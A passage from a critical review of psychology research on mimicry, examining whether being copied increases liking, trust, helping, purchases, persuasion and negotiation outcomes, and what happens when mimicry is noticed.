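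They then preregistered a second experiment. Forty participants from Europe or East Asia each met four avatars, two that looked European and two that looked East Asian. One avatar in each pair copied the participant with a three-second delay. Mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. It also didn't affect behavior in a virtual maze, where participants could choose which avatar to approach and whether to take its advice. It made no difference whether the avatar seemed to share the participant's background.

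Hale and Hamilton calculated that 40 people gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on rapport in the first experiment. The first result was therefore probably a fluke or an overestimate, but this does not show that mimicry has no effect. The Bayes factors favored no effect, but at least one did so by only about 1.6 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence that there is no effect from 50% to about 62%.

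A 2013 study by Verberne and colleagues also had mixed results. A virtual character copied participants' head movements while explaining a task. In a route-planning task, people liked and trusted the mimicking character more and were more willing to let it make decisions. In an investment game with a different character, they did not trust the mimicking character more. Hale and Hamilton suggest in their review that effects on trust may depend on both the mimicker and the task, but chance alone would also often produce different results in two experiments.

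Wicher and colleagues counted seven papers of this kind, of which three reported positive effects, two reported mixed effects and two found none. Their count includes two studies that used physical robots. In one of the positive studies, the virtual character also nodded while the participant was talking, which people may like even without mimicry. To explain the uneven results, Wicher and colleagues suggest that virtual humans may not yet be convincing enough, or that many of the positive findings with human confederates may be false.

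The non-mimicking avatars in these experiments usually moved naturally, whereas many of the human confederates in the older ones barely moved. That difference is a third possible explanation.

### What should mimicry be compared with?

The 1999 comparison left open whether copying raised liking or a nearly motionless partner lowered it. Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023), in *Mimicry or Responsiveness*, tested this by including a partner who moved but didn't copy. In their study, 62 students made facial expressions of emotion for an actress to guess. The students thought she was watching them live, but they were seeing a recording. Their average liking for her on a 7-point scale was 5.79 when she made the same expression as the student before writing down her guess, 5.33 when she made a different expression, and 4.79 when she kept a neutral face.

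The abstract of Kulesza and colleagues' study says that mimicry differed significantly from both a neutral face and mismatched expressions, but the results section contradicts this. Mimicry produced more liking than the neutral face (*d* = 0.96) but did not differ significantly from the mismatched expressions (p = .127). The paper also concludes that mimicry increases liking and that its absence does not reduce it, but the averages don't support that. Average liking for the mismatched expressions was almost exactly halfway between the other two, so about half of the apparent benefit of mimicry may come from having any expression at all. With only about 20 people per group, the study was too small to show whether the other half was real.

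Trzmielewska and colleagues ran a larger, face-to-face version. Student confederates interviewed 538 people for seven minutes each, behaving in one of five ways. Participants then rated how much they liked the interviewer from 1 to 7.

| What the interviewer did | Participants | Median liking |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every second movement after two seconds | 235 | 5.86 |
| Made natural movements unrelated to the participant's | 81 | 5.71 |
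| Had no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 |
| Snapped fingers and rotated a pen for part of the time | 72 | 5.43 |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 |

(The text of the paper gives the median for mimicry as 6.86, but this must be a misprint, since a quarter of those ratings were above 6.71 and half cannot have been above 6.86.)

People liked the mimickers significantly more than the interviewers who sat still or fidgeted, but not significantly more than those who moved naturally or had no instructions. They also liked the latter two groups significantly more than the still interviewers, even though neither group was told to copy anyone. Sitting still therefore seems to account for most of the difference in liking between the mimickers and the still interviewers.

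With groups of 235 and 81, the study had about a 99% chance of detecting an advantage of *d* = 0.56 for mimicry over natural movement, but less than a 50% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2. The average ranks of the ratings hint at a small benefit, very roughly a *d* of a little under 0.3 against natural movement and a little under 0.2 against no instructions.

Nobody filmed the interviews in this experiment, so no one can check whether the confederates followed their instructions. Two extra students ran all the interviews in which the interviewer had no movement instructions, so participants may have been reacting to those two people in particular. These two students presumably also copied participants to some extent, as people normally do, so their interviews are a realistic comparison but not one free of mimicry.

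Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues (2023), in *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, used a stricter comparison. Their confederates talked to each of 180 women for a total of twenty minutes. With some women, the confederate copied each change of posture after three to five seconds. With the others, she responded just as quickly but with a different movement, such as crossing her legs when the participant leaned forward, which the researchers call anti-mimicry. Afterwards, each woman watched a stick figure representing the confederate approach one representing herself on a screen, and stopped it at a comfortable distance.

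The women's scores for perspective taking predicted this distance better than mimicry did, with odds of about 14 to 1, or 6 to 1 after a correction for multiple comparisons. These odds are better evidence about perspective taking than about mimicry, because they compare the two predictors with each other rather than mimicry with no predictor. Still, the best model of the data did not include mimicry. If people enjoy any prompt response, they may have liked anti-mimicry too, which could have hidden an advantage of mimicry over random movement. Rauchbauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a confederate who moved at random might have been a better comparison.

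Larger samples do not always shrink the effect. In *Imagining is Not Observing*, Kulesza, Chrobot and colleagues (2022) had online participants do relaxation exercises, such as massaging their temples. Some then watched a video of a man doing the same exercise, while others looked at a photograph of him. The study had 292 participants in three conditions, and those who saw the video liked him more than those who simply looked at the photograph (*d* = 0.65). But only the video showed him moving, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one with the motionless confederate.

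*The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports an even larger effect, in about 650 people. Participants rated their attitude toward a person at 4.92 out of 7 with mimicry and 3.66 without it. That gap is too large to be chance, but the study had no comparison partner who responded in some other way, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the copying itself.

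### Trust and helping

There is less evidence on trust than on liking, and it is no better. Hale and Hamilton call it inconsistent in their review, and they found no significant effect on trust in either of their own experiments.

They are more confident about helping, which they describe as a reliable consequence of mimicry. The best-known evidence comes from van Baaren and colleagues in 2004. An experimenter took turns with each participant describing advertisements, and mimicked some participants but not others. When she later dropped some pens, those she had mimicked were more likely to pick them up. In follow-up experiments, mimicked people were also more likely to help a different experimenter, and they gave more to charity even when the mimicker had no connection with it. Other researchers have since found a similar effect in 18-month-old infants.

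Some later experiments took place in the street. Fischer-Lokou, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Mimicry and Propagation of Prosocial Behavior in a Natural Setting*, had confederates ask 210 passersby for directions. The confederates copied some people's words, other people's words and gestures, and nothing from the rest. Further down the road, a second confederate asked each person for money, and those who had been copied were more likely to help. Muniak, Genschow and colleagues, in *The spillover effect of mimicry*, report two field experiments with 460 people in total, which also found that mimicry by one person increases helping toward another.

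These studies have the advantage of measuring what people do rather than asking how much they like someone. But Hale and Hamilton did not tally successes and failures for helping as they did for liking, and null results could have gone unpublished here just as easily. The choice of comparison also matters, because a person who hears their own words repeated back may simply feel listened to.

Rauchbauer and colleagues also tested helping. They paid each woman ten euros in coins and left her alone with a collection box for Doctors Without Borders. They also asked how willing she would be to help the confederate. Concern for other people's feelings predicted donations, and that concern and perspective taking together predicted willingness to help. The best model for each outcome did not include mimicry. Because the comparison was again anti-mimicry, this result is evidence against a special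 benefit from copying, but not against a benefit from responding promptly.

In *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*, Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues plan a better test of the 2004 result, a direct replication and extension that *Psychological Science* has accepted in principle. This means the journal reviews the plan before the researchers have results and commits to publishing them even if they show no effect. The team does not appear to have published any results yet. Until it does, confidence that being mimicked makes people more helpful rests largely on studies without that commitment.

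### How large is the effect on liking?

The only meta-analysis of how being mimicked affects liking seems to be a small one in Trzmielewska and colleagues' paper. They pooled the 18 experiments mentioned above and got an effect of *d* = 0.85, larger than the original result. They found no significant sign of publication bias, though their test often misses it with so few studies.

The average of 0.85 is hard to trust. The results vary far more than chance would explain, and their reported spread suggests that the true effect in a new, similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.7. The analysis omits the virtual-reality experiments, as well as Majka and Rauchbauer, whose results were less favorable. At least one entry also looks wrong. The analysis lists van Swol's 2003 experiment with an effect of 0.62 and a p-value of .64, but an effect that large in two groups of 27 would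 have a p-value of about .03.

The choice of comparison seems to matter here too. The listed effects have a simple average of 1.01 in the 11 experiments that compared mimicry with a still or expressionless partner, and 0.56 in the seven that compared it with a partner who moved without copying. But Kulesza is an author of seven of those 11 experiments, and those seven average 1.19. The other four average 0.70, not much higher than 0.56. Some of the difference may therefore come from one group's procedures, including the recorded actress, rather than from stillness itself.

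People seem to like a partner who copies them more than one who sits still, probably by half a standard deviation or more. When the comparison is with a partner who moves normally, older experiments suggest a similar difference, but they were small. Larger, more recent experiments suggest a difference nearer 0.2 standard deviations, and zero remains plausible. At 0.2, a randomly chosen person who was copied would rate their partner higher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 56 times in 100, compared with 65 for the effect reported in 1999.

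Nearly all of this evidence concerns faces and bodies. Wicher, Krumhuber and Murata (2025) found that copying participants' choices had a stronger influence on how they felt about the copier than copying their movements did. Copying choices, though, is closer to agreeing with someone than to mimicking their manner. Copying someone's words is closer to what a chatbot does when it mirrors a user's style. *Does it pay to imitate*, the most direct test of this, found no evidence that people gain socially by reusing a partner's words.

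## Does deliberate mimicry work in sales, persuasion and negotiation?

Strategic mimicry is copying someone on purpose to gain a sale, a concession, agreement or goodwill. It succeeds if the other person then pays, signs or gives way, and a customer can buy without liking the salesperson.

### Tips, purchases and donations

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren and colleagues, 2003), a waitress at an American-style restaurant in the southern Netherlands repeated orders word for word to half her customers. To the others she said something positive, such as "Coming right up!" The customers whose orders she repeated left larger tips. Their average tip almost doubled, to nearly three guilders (a little over a dollar), according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which summarized a report in *Nature*.

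Those customers may have tipped more because they felt reassured. A waitress who repeats an order shows that she heard it correctly, while "Coming right up!" leaves some doubt. To account for this, the researchers had staff write some orders down in front of the customer, and repeating the order still brought larger tips. In a second experiment, tips for repeated orders were also higher than those recorded before the study began, so lower tips when the waitress avoided repeating did not fully explain the difference. But she always knew which customers she was copying, and she may have been a little warmer to them.

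The field experiments by Muniak and colleagues are a useful check because they also used spoken words and compared copying with natural behavior. An experimenter either repeated what people said or talked to them normally, and then the experimenter or someone else asked for a donation to charity. Copying made people more likely to donate, whoever asked, but it did not increase the amount they were willing to give. The researchers' Bayesian analysis suggested that the effect is weaker than earlier work had assumed. Repeating people's words therefore seems to make them somewhat more generous, though probably not twice as generous.

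In *Retail salespeople's mimicry of customers*, Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues (2011) instructed four sales clerks to copy the words and gestures of some customers but not others. Of the customers they copied, 78.8% bought something, compared with 61.8% of the rest, a difference of about one extra sale for every six customers. The copied customers also took the clerk's suggestions more often and, as they left, rated both the clerk and the store more highly. In a second experiment, which added a baseline condition, mimicry again affected customers' behavior.

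The retail figures should carry little weight until an unconnected group gets similar ones, because other work by Nicolas Guéguen, one of the experiment's authors, has been called into question. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers published a critique of his papers, questioning the plausibility of his results. A university inquiry cleared him in 2019, but journals later retracted some of his papers. His 2009 paper on mimicry and courtship now carries an expression of concern, a notice by which a journal warns readers about possible problems. That notice does not cover the retail experiment, and doubts about one paper do not show that another is wrong. The same caution applies to the 2011 experiment in which confederates asked 210 passersby for directions, because Guéguen was an author of that paper too.

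*Attractive Chameleons Sell* (Kulesza, Szypowska and colleagues, 2014) reports a Polish-led team's store experiment with 150 female customers. An attractive or less attractive salesperson copied the customer's gestures, made the opposite gestures or did neither, which gave six groups of about 25 customers. Customers spent the most and rated the service highest when an attractive salesperson copied them. They gave much lower ratings and were less inclined to come back when a less attractive salesperson made the opposite gestures. Neither finding shows that an ordinary-looking clerk would sell more by copying customers, and the second is mainly a reason not to make opposite gestures.

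### When the seller admits to a stake

Tanner, Ferraro and colleagues (2008) controlled what the seller said more tightly in their laboratory experiments, reported in *Of Chameleons and Consumption*. A presenter who did not know the hypothesis interviewed Duke University students about soft drinks, then offered them a new sports drink called Vigor, actually a clear version of Gatorade. With some students, he mirrored their posture and gestures after a second or two and repeated back every other answer, for example "So you drink Coke and Sprite mostly." With the rest, he took the opposite posture and gave replies such as "Ok, I got your views on that one."

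The analysis covered 37 students. On a scale from 0 to 10, the copied students rated their likelihood of buying Vigor at 6.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The copied students also drank more of it, 111 grams against 70.

An interviewer who says "Ok, I got your views on that one" while holding the opposite posture comes across as rather cold. Tanner and colleagues mention a similar study in which the presenter sat in a neutral position, with much the same pattern of results. But experiments on liking suggest that people also like a partner less when that partner sits still, so neither comparison shows what copying adds to normal, attentive behavior.

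In the next experiment, 52 students tried cheese straws. The presenter told half of them he was helping the manufacturer with its marketing and would earn more if the company found the messages persuasive, which might be expected to make them wary. He told the other half he had no connection with the manufacturer.

| | No stake: not copied | No stake: copied | Paid: not copied | Paid: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
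| Enjoyed the taste (0–10) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Would buy them (0–10) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Expected them to succeed (0–10) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Grams eaten | 8.5 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

Mimicry had a larger effect on enjoyment and buying intentions when the presenter had disclosed his financial stake in the product. Tanner and colleagues' explanation is that being mimicked makes people want to help, and a presenter whose pay depends on the product more obviously needs help. If they are right, telling customers about a financial interest would not protect them from mimicry and could make it more effective.

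The evidence for this is weak, though it would matter a good deal to anyone who relies on disclosure to keep selling honest. On the other two measures, copying made more difference when the presenter had *no* stake. The test that combined all four measures was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05), and each group had only about 13 students. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment.

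### Does copying change minds?

People can buy a snack, or say they would, without changing their opinions. They can also call someone persuasive without being persuaded, so the high persuasiveness ratings that mimickers received in van Swol's 2003 experiment are not enough to establish that mimicry changes opinions.

In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) measured how much participants wearing virtual-reality headsets agreed with a computer-generated character arguing for a campus security rule requiring students to carry identification. The character's head repeated some participants' own head movements after four seconds, while for the rest it replayed a previous participant's movements. The mimicked participants agreed more with the message and rated the character more favorably.

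The analysis has a weakness, though. The Psychologist gives the sample as 69 students, and the researchers excluded eight who noticed the copying. Only students whose movements the character copied could notice it, so all eight came from that group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the copied group lost nearly a quarter of its members. Those eight may have been the most attentive or skeptical listeners, and similar students in the other group stayed in the analysis, where they could have lowered that group's average agreement.

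Later experiments with virtual characters, including Hale and Hamilton's and Verberne's, have not reliably found that people are more willing to follow a character's lead when it copies them. The evidence that copying changes opinions therefore comes mainly from this one experiment.

Bailenson and Yee nevertheless predicted that "algorithmic mimics may become commonplace" in chat rooms and video games as well as in virtual reality, with designers deciding how subtle the copying should be.

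### Bargaining face to face

Negotiators have more reason than shoppers to resist charm, since they usually expect the other side to hide things. Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2008), in *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, tested mimicry on MBA students taking a negotiation course.

In the first experiment, 104 students formed pairs of one recruiter and one job candidate, who had up to 30 minutes to settle eight terms of employment. Each possible outcome was worth a certain number of points to each side. The two sides wanted the same thing on two terms and opposite things on two others. Of the remaining four, two mattered more to the candidate and two mattered more to the recruiter, so splitting the difference on all four would earn a pair fewer points than trading concessions, with each side giving way on the terms it cared about less. To find those trades, negotiators had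 to learn what the other side wanted.

Five minutes before the start, some students read a message advising them to copy their partner's mannerisms, such as rubbing the face or leaning back, but subtly enough that the partner would not notice. The others read advice to keep their planning document in mind. Each pair had at most one copier. The copiers later said they had followed the advice about a third of the time, and none of their partners noticed.

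| Who copied | Pairs | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 16 | 6,431 | 6,356 | 12,788 |
| Candidate | 18 | 5,639 | 6,628 | 12,267 |
| Neither | 18 | 5,611 | 6,128 | 11,739 |

Pairs with a copier earned more in total than pairs without one (p = .02). Most of the extra points went to the copier, and the other side lost nothing. The evidence that copiers helped themselves is weaker than the evidence that they helped the pair, because the copier's gain was statistically significant only after Maddux and colleagues adjusted for the other side's score. Without that adjustment, neither the 820-point gain for recruiters nor the 500-point gain for candidates would be significant, because the scores vary so much. The adjustment is reasonable in a task where one side often gains at the other's expense. But it holds one side's points constant,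 so any extra points for the other side are also extra points for the pair, and the result does little to show who got the larger share.

In the second experiment, another 62 students negotiated the sale of a gas station. The buyer could pay at most $500,000, and the seller needed at least $553,000, so no deal was possible on price alone. But the seller planned to sail around the world and would need a job afterwards, while the buyer needed managers for the station. A pair could reach a deal if the seller disclosed these plans and the buyer offered a job as part of the sale.

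When the buyer copied the seller, 10 of 15 pairs reached an acceptable deal, compared with 2 of 16 when the buyer did not. With so few pairs, the true difference could be from about 25 to 80 percentage points, but even the low end would be a large effect for five minutes of instruction. No independent team seems to have repeated this experiment.

Copying may not fully explain the result. Buyers had to watch the seller closely to copy them, while the message to the other buyers directed their attention to their own notes. A buyer who watches the seller for 45 minutes may pick up hints about the sailing trip even without copying any gestures. A better comparison would have been with buyers told to pay close attention to the seller without copying anything.

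Maddux and colleagues also asked both sides how much they trusted the other person, how much rapport they felt and how much they had liked them. Of those six ratings, only the seller's trust in the buyer rose with the amount of copying the buyer reported (p = .006, which would remain significant after a correction for six tests). Maddux and colleagues conclude that copying produced trust, which produced deals. But the sellers answered these questions after the negotiation, so some may have trusted the buyer more because they had just sold their gas station and secured a job to come home to.

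Maddux and colleagues disclose a third experiment, in which mimicry had no significant effect on the outcome. Its 56 pairs, more than in either of the other two, negotiated over a single issue on which one side's gain was the other's loss. Mimicry may therefore help people discover a trade that benefits both sides, but there is no good evidence that it gets anyone a better price.

### Copying words in a text chat

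The closest human precedent for a chatbot that mirrors its user is a pair of experiments in which people negotiated through a chat program. In *Early words that work*, Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011) used the same recruiter-and-candidate exercise and told some recruiters to copy the candidate's emoticons, jargon, grammar and abbreviations. They also varied when the recruiters did this, on the theory that people decide early whether to trust someone.

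In the first experiment, 66 MBA students in Thailand had an hour to negotiate in English as recruiters or candidates. Recruiters told to copy the candidate in the first ten minutes averaged 6,182 points, compared with 4,345 for those told to copy in the last ten minutes and 4,691 for those not told to copy. The early copiers did significantly better than the late ones (p = .012), but their advantage over recruiters not told to copy fell just short of significance (p = .056). Candidates did no worse when the recruiter copied them.

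The early copiers did not stick closely to their instructions. They reported copying 35% of the time in the first ten minutes and 28% in the last ten. For the second experiment, with 48 Dutch and American executives in the United States, Swaab and colleagues therefore had coders count the copying in the transcripts. In the first ten minutes, early copiers echoed the candidate about three times and late copiers about once (0.32 and 0.10 times a minute). Early copiers again earned more, 6,183 points against 4,758 (p = .037).

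Two extra acts of mimicry seem unlikely to have added 1,400 points. The coders also counted some ordinary politeness as mimicry, such as when a candidate asked "How are you doing today?" and the recruiter answered "Good. How are you doing?" Recruiters who were polite at the start may simply have got on better with their candidates.

In the second experiment, candidates earned 4,867 points when the recruiter copied them early and 6,542 when the recruiter copied them late. The pairs' combined scores were about the same either way, so recruiters who copied early got a larger share. The experiment had no group without instructions to copy, so it is unclear whether early copying hurt candidates or late copying helped them.

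An exploratory analysis suggests the latter. Late copiers tended to repeat words such as "ok" and "agree", and recruiters who did this more toward the end earned somewhat fewer points, and candidates trusted them less. Repeating "agree" at the end of a negotiation is a way of giving in as well as a way of matching the other person's style. Early copiers more often repeated cheerful words such as "great" and "exciting", which were associated with more trust and more points. Even in a study of wording, it is hard to separate mimicry from agreement and mood.

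*When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win* (Muir, Joinson and colleagues, 2020) reports an independent test of copying in text, though not of its timing. In the study, 84 students in Britain negotiated the same employment terms in pairs over an instant messenger. In a third of the pairs both students were told to copy each other's words, in a third only one was, and in the rest neither was. Students told to copy earned 5,040 points on average, and the others earned 3,628 (p = .05). Pair totals were highest when both students copied and lowest when neither did.

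That supports the earlier finding, but less firmly than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the copiers in the analysis had partners who were also copying, so their higher scores do not show that a copier does better than the person being copied. Muir and colleagues also left out ten pairs who had not settled all eight terms in time. They report that six of the 14 pairs in which both students copied were among those ten, but the group sizes they give for the remaining pairs imply that it was four. Either way, copying may have made it harder to finish, which the analysis of points would not show because it excludes the pairs who did not finish.

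In the transcripts, pairs with instructions to copy became more alike in their use of question words such as "how" and "what", and this similarity statistically accounted for their higher totals. This is one clue to how copying might help. If one negotiator asks "what matters most to you?" and the other asks a similar question back, both learn something they can use to make trades. The benefit would then come from the answers, and a negotiator could get it by asking questions in any style.

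These studies differ on what the copied person feels. In the gas-station experiment, copying raised trust but not rapport or liking. In the study by Muir and colleagues, students who did not copy but had a copying partner rated their rapport at 16.8 on a scale from 3 to 21, against 12.3 in pairs where nobody copied. Trust and liking did not differ significantly, though both averages were higher with a copier and the groups were small. Swaab and colleagues reported more trust in early copiers than in late ones, but half of their trust measure was a question about feeling "on the same page", which is closer to rapport. The claim that copying someone's words earns their trust has not yet been cleanly replicated.

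### Style matching without instructions

Other studies measure how similar two negotiators' language is, usually with language style matching (LSM), and test whether greater similarity is associated with better outcomes. The researchers don't tell either negotiator to mimic the other, so these results are correlational, even when other parts of the study are experimental.

Deliberate copying had little effect on language style matching (LSM) scores in the experiment by Muir and colleagues. The average LSM was 0.73 when neither student had instructions to copy, 0.75 when one did and 0.82 when both did, so most of the similarity was there without instructions. LSM also did not predict how many points a pair earned.

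*Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations* (Ireland and Henderson, 2014) reports a study in which 64 pairs had 20 minutes to agree on four issues over instant messenger, with each person pursuing only their own gain. Pairs with higher language style matching (LSM) scores were more socially engaged but less focused on the task, and they were more likely to reach an impasse. The correlation fits two explanations. These pairs may have enjoyed chatting and run out of time, or people locked in an argument may start to sound alike, as when one answers "you never said that" with "you never asked".

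Other studies suggest the opposite. Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic style matching and negotiation outcome*, compared the language of police negotiators and hostage takers in nine real incidents. In those that ended peacefully, the two sides coordinated their turns better, returned each other's positive emotion and talked more about the present than the past. The stakes were high, but nine cases are very few for a comparison across 18 categories of language. With that many categories, chance alone can be expected to produce about one significant correlation.

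Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *The Cooperation Link*, tried to explain the contradictions with three experiments that varied whether pairs cooperated or competed and whether the two people had equal power. They measured how closely the two people's styles matched. When people cooperated as equals, successful pairs matched more. In competitive negotiations, matching was associated with better outcomes when one side had more power. Richardson and colleagues suggest that people have expectations about who should match whom, and that matching harms an interaction when it violates them.

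The weaker party often does more of the matching. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis of the US Supreme Court in which speakers with less power matched the language of those with more, and another of the Watergate tapes in which Nixon's aides generally matched the president. John Dean stopped doing so in his last recorded conversation with Nixon, after realizing he was to take the blame. In police interviews, confessions tended to come when the suspect's language moved toward the interviewer's. A language style matching (LSM) score alone does not show who is matching whom.

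## What happens when mimicry is noticed or unwelcome?

Maddux and colleagues advised their MBA students to copy a negotiating partner subtly enough that the partner would not notice. Most researchers also assume that mimicry works only while it goes unnoticed, but very few had tested this by 2016, as Hale and Hamilton pointed out in their review. Researchers usually ask participants at the end whether they noticed anything, then exclude those who did. That is sensible in a study of unconscious copying, but it removes the people whose reactions would show whether noticing matters.

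### How often do people notice?

How often people notice mimicry varies widely. Almost nobody noticed it in the 1999 experiment, and nobody did with VIRTUO, the virtual shopper, but about a fifth of participants did in one of the avatar experiments.

*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people can detect a computer that mimics them. The first experiment was a simplified Turing test in which participants, taking part in pairs, tried to tell a human from a computer by only one kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they were significantly worse than chance at identifying the human. People who couldn't tell the difference would have scored at chance, so the copying must have misled participants into taking the computer for the person.

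In the second experiment, a virtual character gave a persuasive speech while copying the listener's head movements. The character copied the movements as a mirror image, copied them anatomically, or shifted them to another axis, so that a nod might become a turn of the head. Participants were more likely to detect the mirror-image copying than the other two kinds. Hale and Hamilton report an overall detection rate of 80%.

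VIRTUO earned better ratings for mirror-image copying than for anatomical copying, and the kind people prefer may also be easier to notice, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy undetected. Hale and Hamilton say a shorter delay probably makes copying easier to detect as well. Some of the variation in detection rates may come from how researchers ask, since a vague question about whether anything seemed odd will probably identify fewer people who noticed than a direct question about copying.

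### Does noticing spoil the effect?

Participants who noticed the copying in that second experiment rated the character as significantly less warm and trustworthy than those who did not. This is the main direct evidence for the common claim, but it has a serious weakness because Bailenson and colleagues could control how the character moved but not which participants noticed the copying.

Participants who notice the copying could give the character lower ratings even if noticing has no effect on them. Suppose half of the participants are skeptics who would rate the character's warmth 4 out of 7 whatever it did, and the other half are more trusting and would rate it 6. If all the skeptics notice the copying but only 60% of the trusting participants do, then 80% notice overall, and the average rating is 4.75 among those who notice and 6 among those who don't. Disliking the character could also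 lead people to notice the copying, because someone who finds it creepy from the start may watch it more closely.

A better experiment would randomly choose which participants to tell about the copying. It would also need to tell some people that a character was copying them when it was not, since anyone might like a partner less after hearing of a trick. Studies like this seem to be rare. In a 2002 brain-imaging experiment by Decety and colleagues, participants handled small objects and knew before each block whether an experimenter on a live video link would imitate them, but the researchers measured brain activity, not liking or trust.

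In 2023, Wessler and colleagues compared strong with subtle mimicry in negotiations where one side's gain was the other's loss. Strong mimicry impaired liking and trust. It is presumably easier to notice, but it may also be worse in other ways, since a negotiator who is copying gestures has less attention for the conversation.

People can also notice copying and not mind. Customers in the Dutch restaurant almost certainly noticed the waitress repeating their orders, and they still tipped more. A waitress has an obvious, innocent reason to repeat an order, but there is no such reason for a virtual character to copy a listener's every nod during a persuasive speech. People may resent the apparent motive more than the copying itself.

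### Copying that is out of place

Copying may also backfire when nobody consciously notices it. In *The schema-driven chameleon*, Dalton and colleagues (2010) argue that people have unspoken expectations about who copies whom, and that conversation takes more effort when a partner violates those expectations. In three experiments, participants talked to a confederate and then did a demanding task, such as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word like "red" printed in blue.

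Participants did worse on the task after talking to a peer who had not copied them. When the confederate was of a different race, they instead did worse after being copied. They also did worse when copied by a confederate acting as leader than by one acting as follower. This fits the finding that the weaker party in a conversation often does more of the matching, so a superior who copies a subordinate is behaving unusually.

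These experiments assume that self-control draws on a limited supply, so a tiring conversation leaves less for the next task. Psychologists have lost much of their confidence in this assumption. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues coordinated a test of it across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Dalton's fourth experiment depends less on this assumption because it measured the strain during the conversation, by making participants divide their attention.

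*You Give Me the Chills* (Leander, Chartrand and Bargh, 2012) measured reactions to mimicry even more indirectly, by how cold people felt. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Social Psychology A Chilly Reception*, a female researcher in the first study greeted 40 undergraduates in either a chatty or a remote, professional way. While they described photographs together, she either subtly copied the student or strenuously avoided doing so. Later she asked how cold the room was. Students felt colder when she had been chatty without copying them, or professional while copying them.

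In the second study, people who thought of themselves as highly independent of others judged the room to be colder after being copied, while those who defined themselves by their relationships judged it colder when they had not been copied. In the third study, people judged the room colder after someone of another race copied them than after someone of their own race did.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The study split forty students into four groups of about ten, so a difference between two groups had to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. People are also bad at estimating temperature. In an earlier experiment on social exclusion, participants' estimates of the room temperature ranged from 54 to 104 degrees Fahrenheit, according to 6abc's *The "cold shoulder" is real*. Later research on whether social feelings change perceived temperature has had mixed results.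 Even if the effect is real, feeling a little cold is quite different from disliking or distrusting someone.

A few studies with more ordinary measures also suggest that the reaction depends on who is being copied. Vrijsen and colleagues had women listen to two virtual characters, one of which copied their head movements. Most of the women preferred the one that copied them, but women with high social anxiety rated the two about equally. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found that Latino participants in the United States felt anxious when an interviewer did not copy them, but Anglo participants did not feel anxious.

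Hale and Hamilton suggest that mimicry has good effects only where people expect it. This would be a problem for the self-other overlap account, which implies that a stranger from another group should gain the most from copying, because there is less overlap to begin with. The contingency account fits this better if people are tuned to a particular amount of responsiveness, as infants seem to be. Infants respond well to a stranger who reacts to them about as reliably as their usual caregiver does, but not to one who reacts much more or much less reliably.

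"Expected mimicry" can explain almost any result afterwards, because if copying fails to please, one can always say that people did not expect it. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure participants' expectations before the conversation starts. The later experiments on race and background, with confederates and avatars, have not settled the matter.

### How copying looks to a third person

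So far, only the person being copied has judged the mimicry. Other people may also be watching, and what they know about the situation changes what the copying means.

In 2011 Kavanagh and colleagues showed people recorded interviews in which the interviewee either copied the interviewer's mannerisms or did not. When the interviewer was unfriendly, observers judged the interviewee who copied to be less competent. Mirroring a rude interviewer may therefore win that person over but lose the respect of people watching.

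Observers don't always disapprove of mimicry. Lakens and Stel found, also in 2011, that people attribute rapport to others they see moving in step. Kühn and colleagues showed participants in a brain scanner films of conversations, shot from the viewpoint of a person whose partner either copied them or made contrasting movements. Copying produced more activity in a frontal brain region, and this activity rose with the participants' ratings of closeness. Unlike those who saw the unfriendly interviewer, observers in these two experiments were given no reason to dislike the person being copied.

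### Guilt, conformity and self-esteem

Even successful mimicry does not necessarily benefit the person being copied. Researchers long described mimicry as social glue and mainly measured what it did for the mimicker, but some have since looked for downsides for the person being copied.

Muniak and Kulesza (2024), in *The Impact of Mimicry Behavior on Guilt*, found an effect they were not looking for. They expected mimicry to relieve guilt by making people feel they belonged. In three of their six studies, participants filled in a survey on a computer that crashed at the 49th of 75 questions, and the experimenter told them that the error had destroyed 19 other people's surveys. In the other three, participants wrote about something that had recently made them feel guilty. Each participant then spent ten minutes discussing the education system with an interviewer who copied their gestures,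 their words, both or neither.

Participants reported more guilt after the copying in all six studies, though the difference was significant in only three. The pooled effect across the 414 participants was 0.43 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.23 to 0.62. The two studies that combined gestures and words had the smallest effects, and Muniak and Kulesza wonder whether that was too much mimicry. But the six results varied no more than chance would explain, so the smaller effects may be due to chance.

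Muniak and Kulesza suggest that being mimicked, like looking in a mirror, makes people more aware of themselves and therefore of what they have done wrong. But the participants in the comparison group talked to someone who sat rigidly or said little more than "okay", so the difference may instead arise because people forget their wrongdoing more easily in front of someone who seems not to care. Muniak and Kulesza raise this possibility themselves, and they also warn that the individual studies were small and that averaging one's own studies can mislead. Their scale combined guilt with shame, humiliation and regret. Both groups scored low on it in the first study, where the mimicked participants averaged 2.60 out of 7 and the others 1.77.

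There is even less evidence for other costs of mimicry. Leander, Chartrand and Wood found in 2011 that mimicry can make people behave more in line with stereotypes of their own group, including unflattering ones they don't believe. In a 2021 study by Muniak and colleagues, people lied more to someone who copied them, whereas Guéguen found in 2013 that people who were copied gave more honest answers. Doubts about some of Guéguen's other work make this contradiction hard to interpret.

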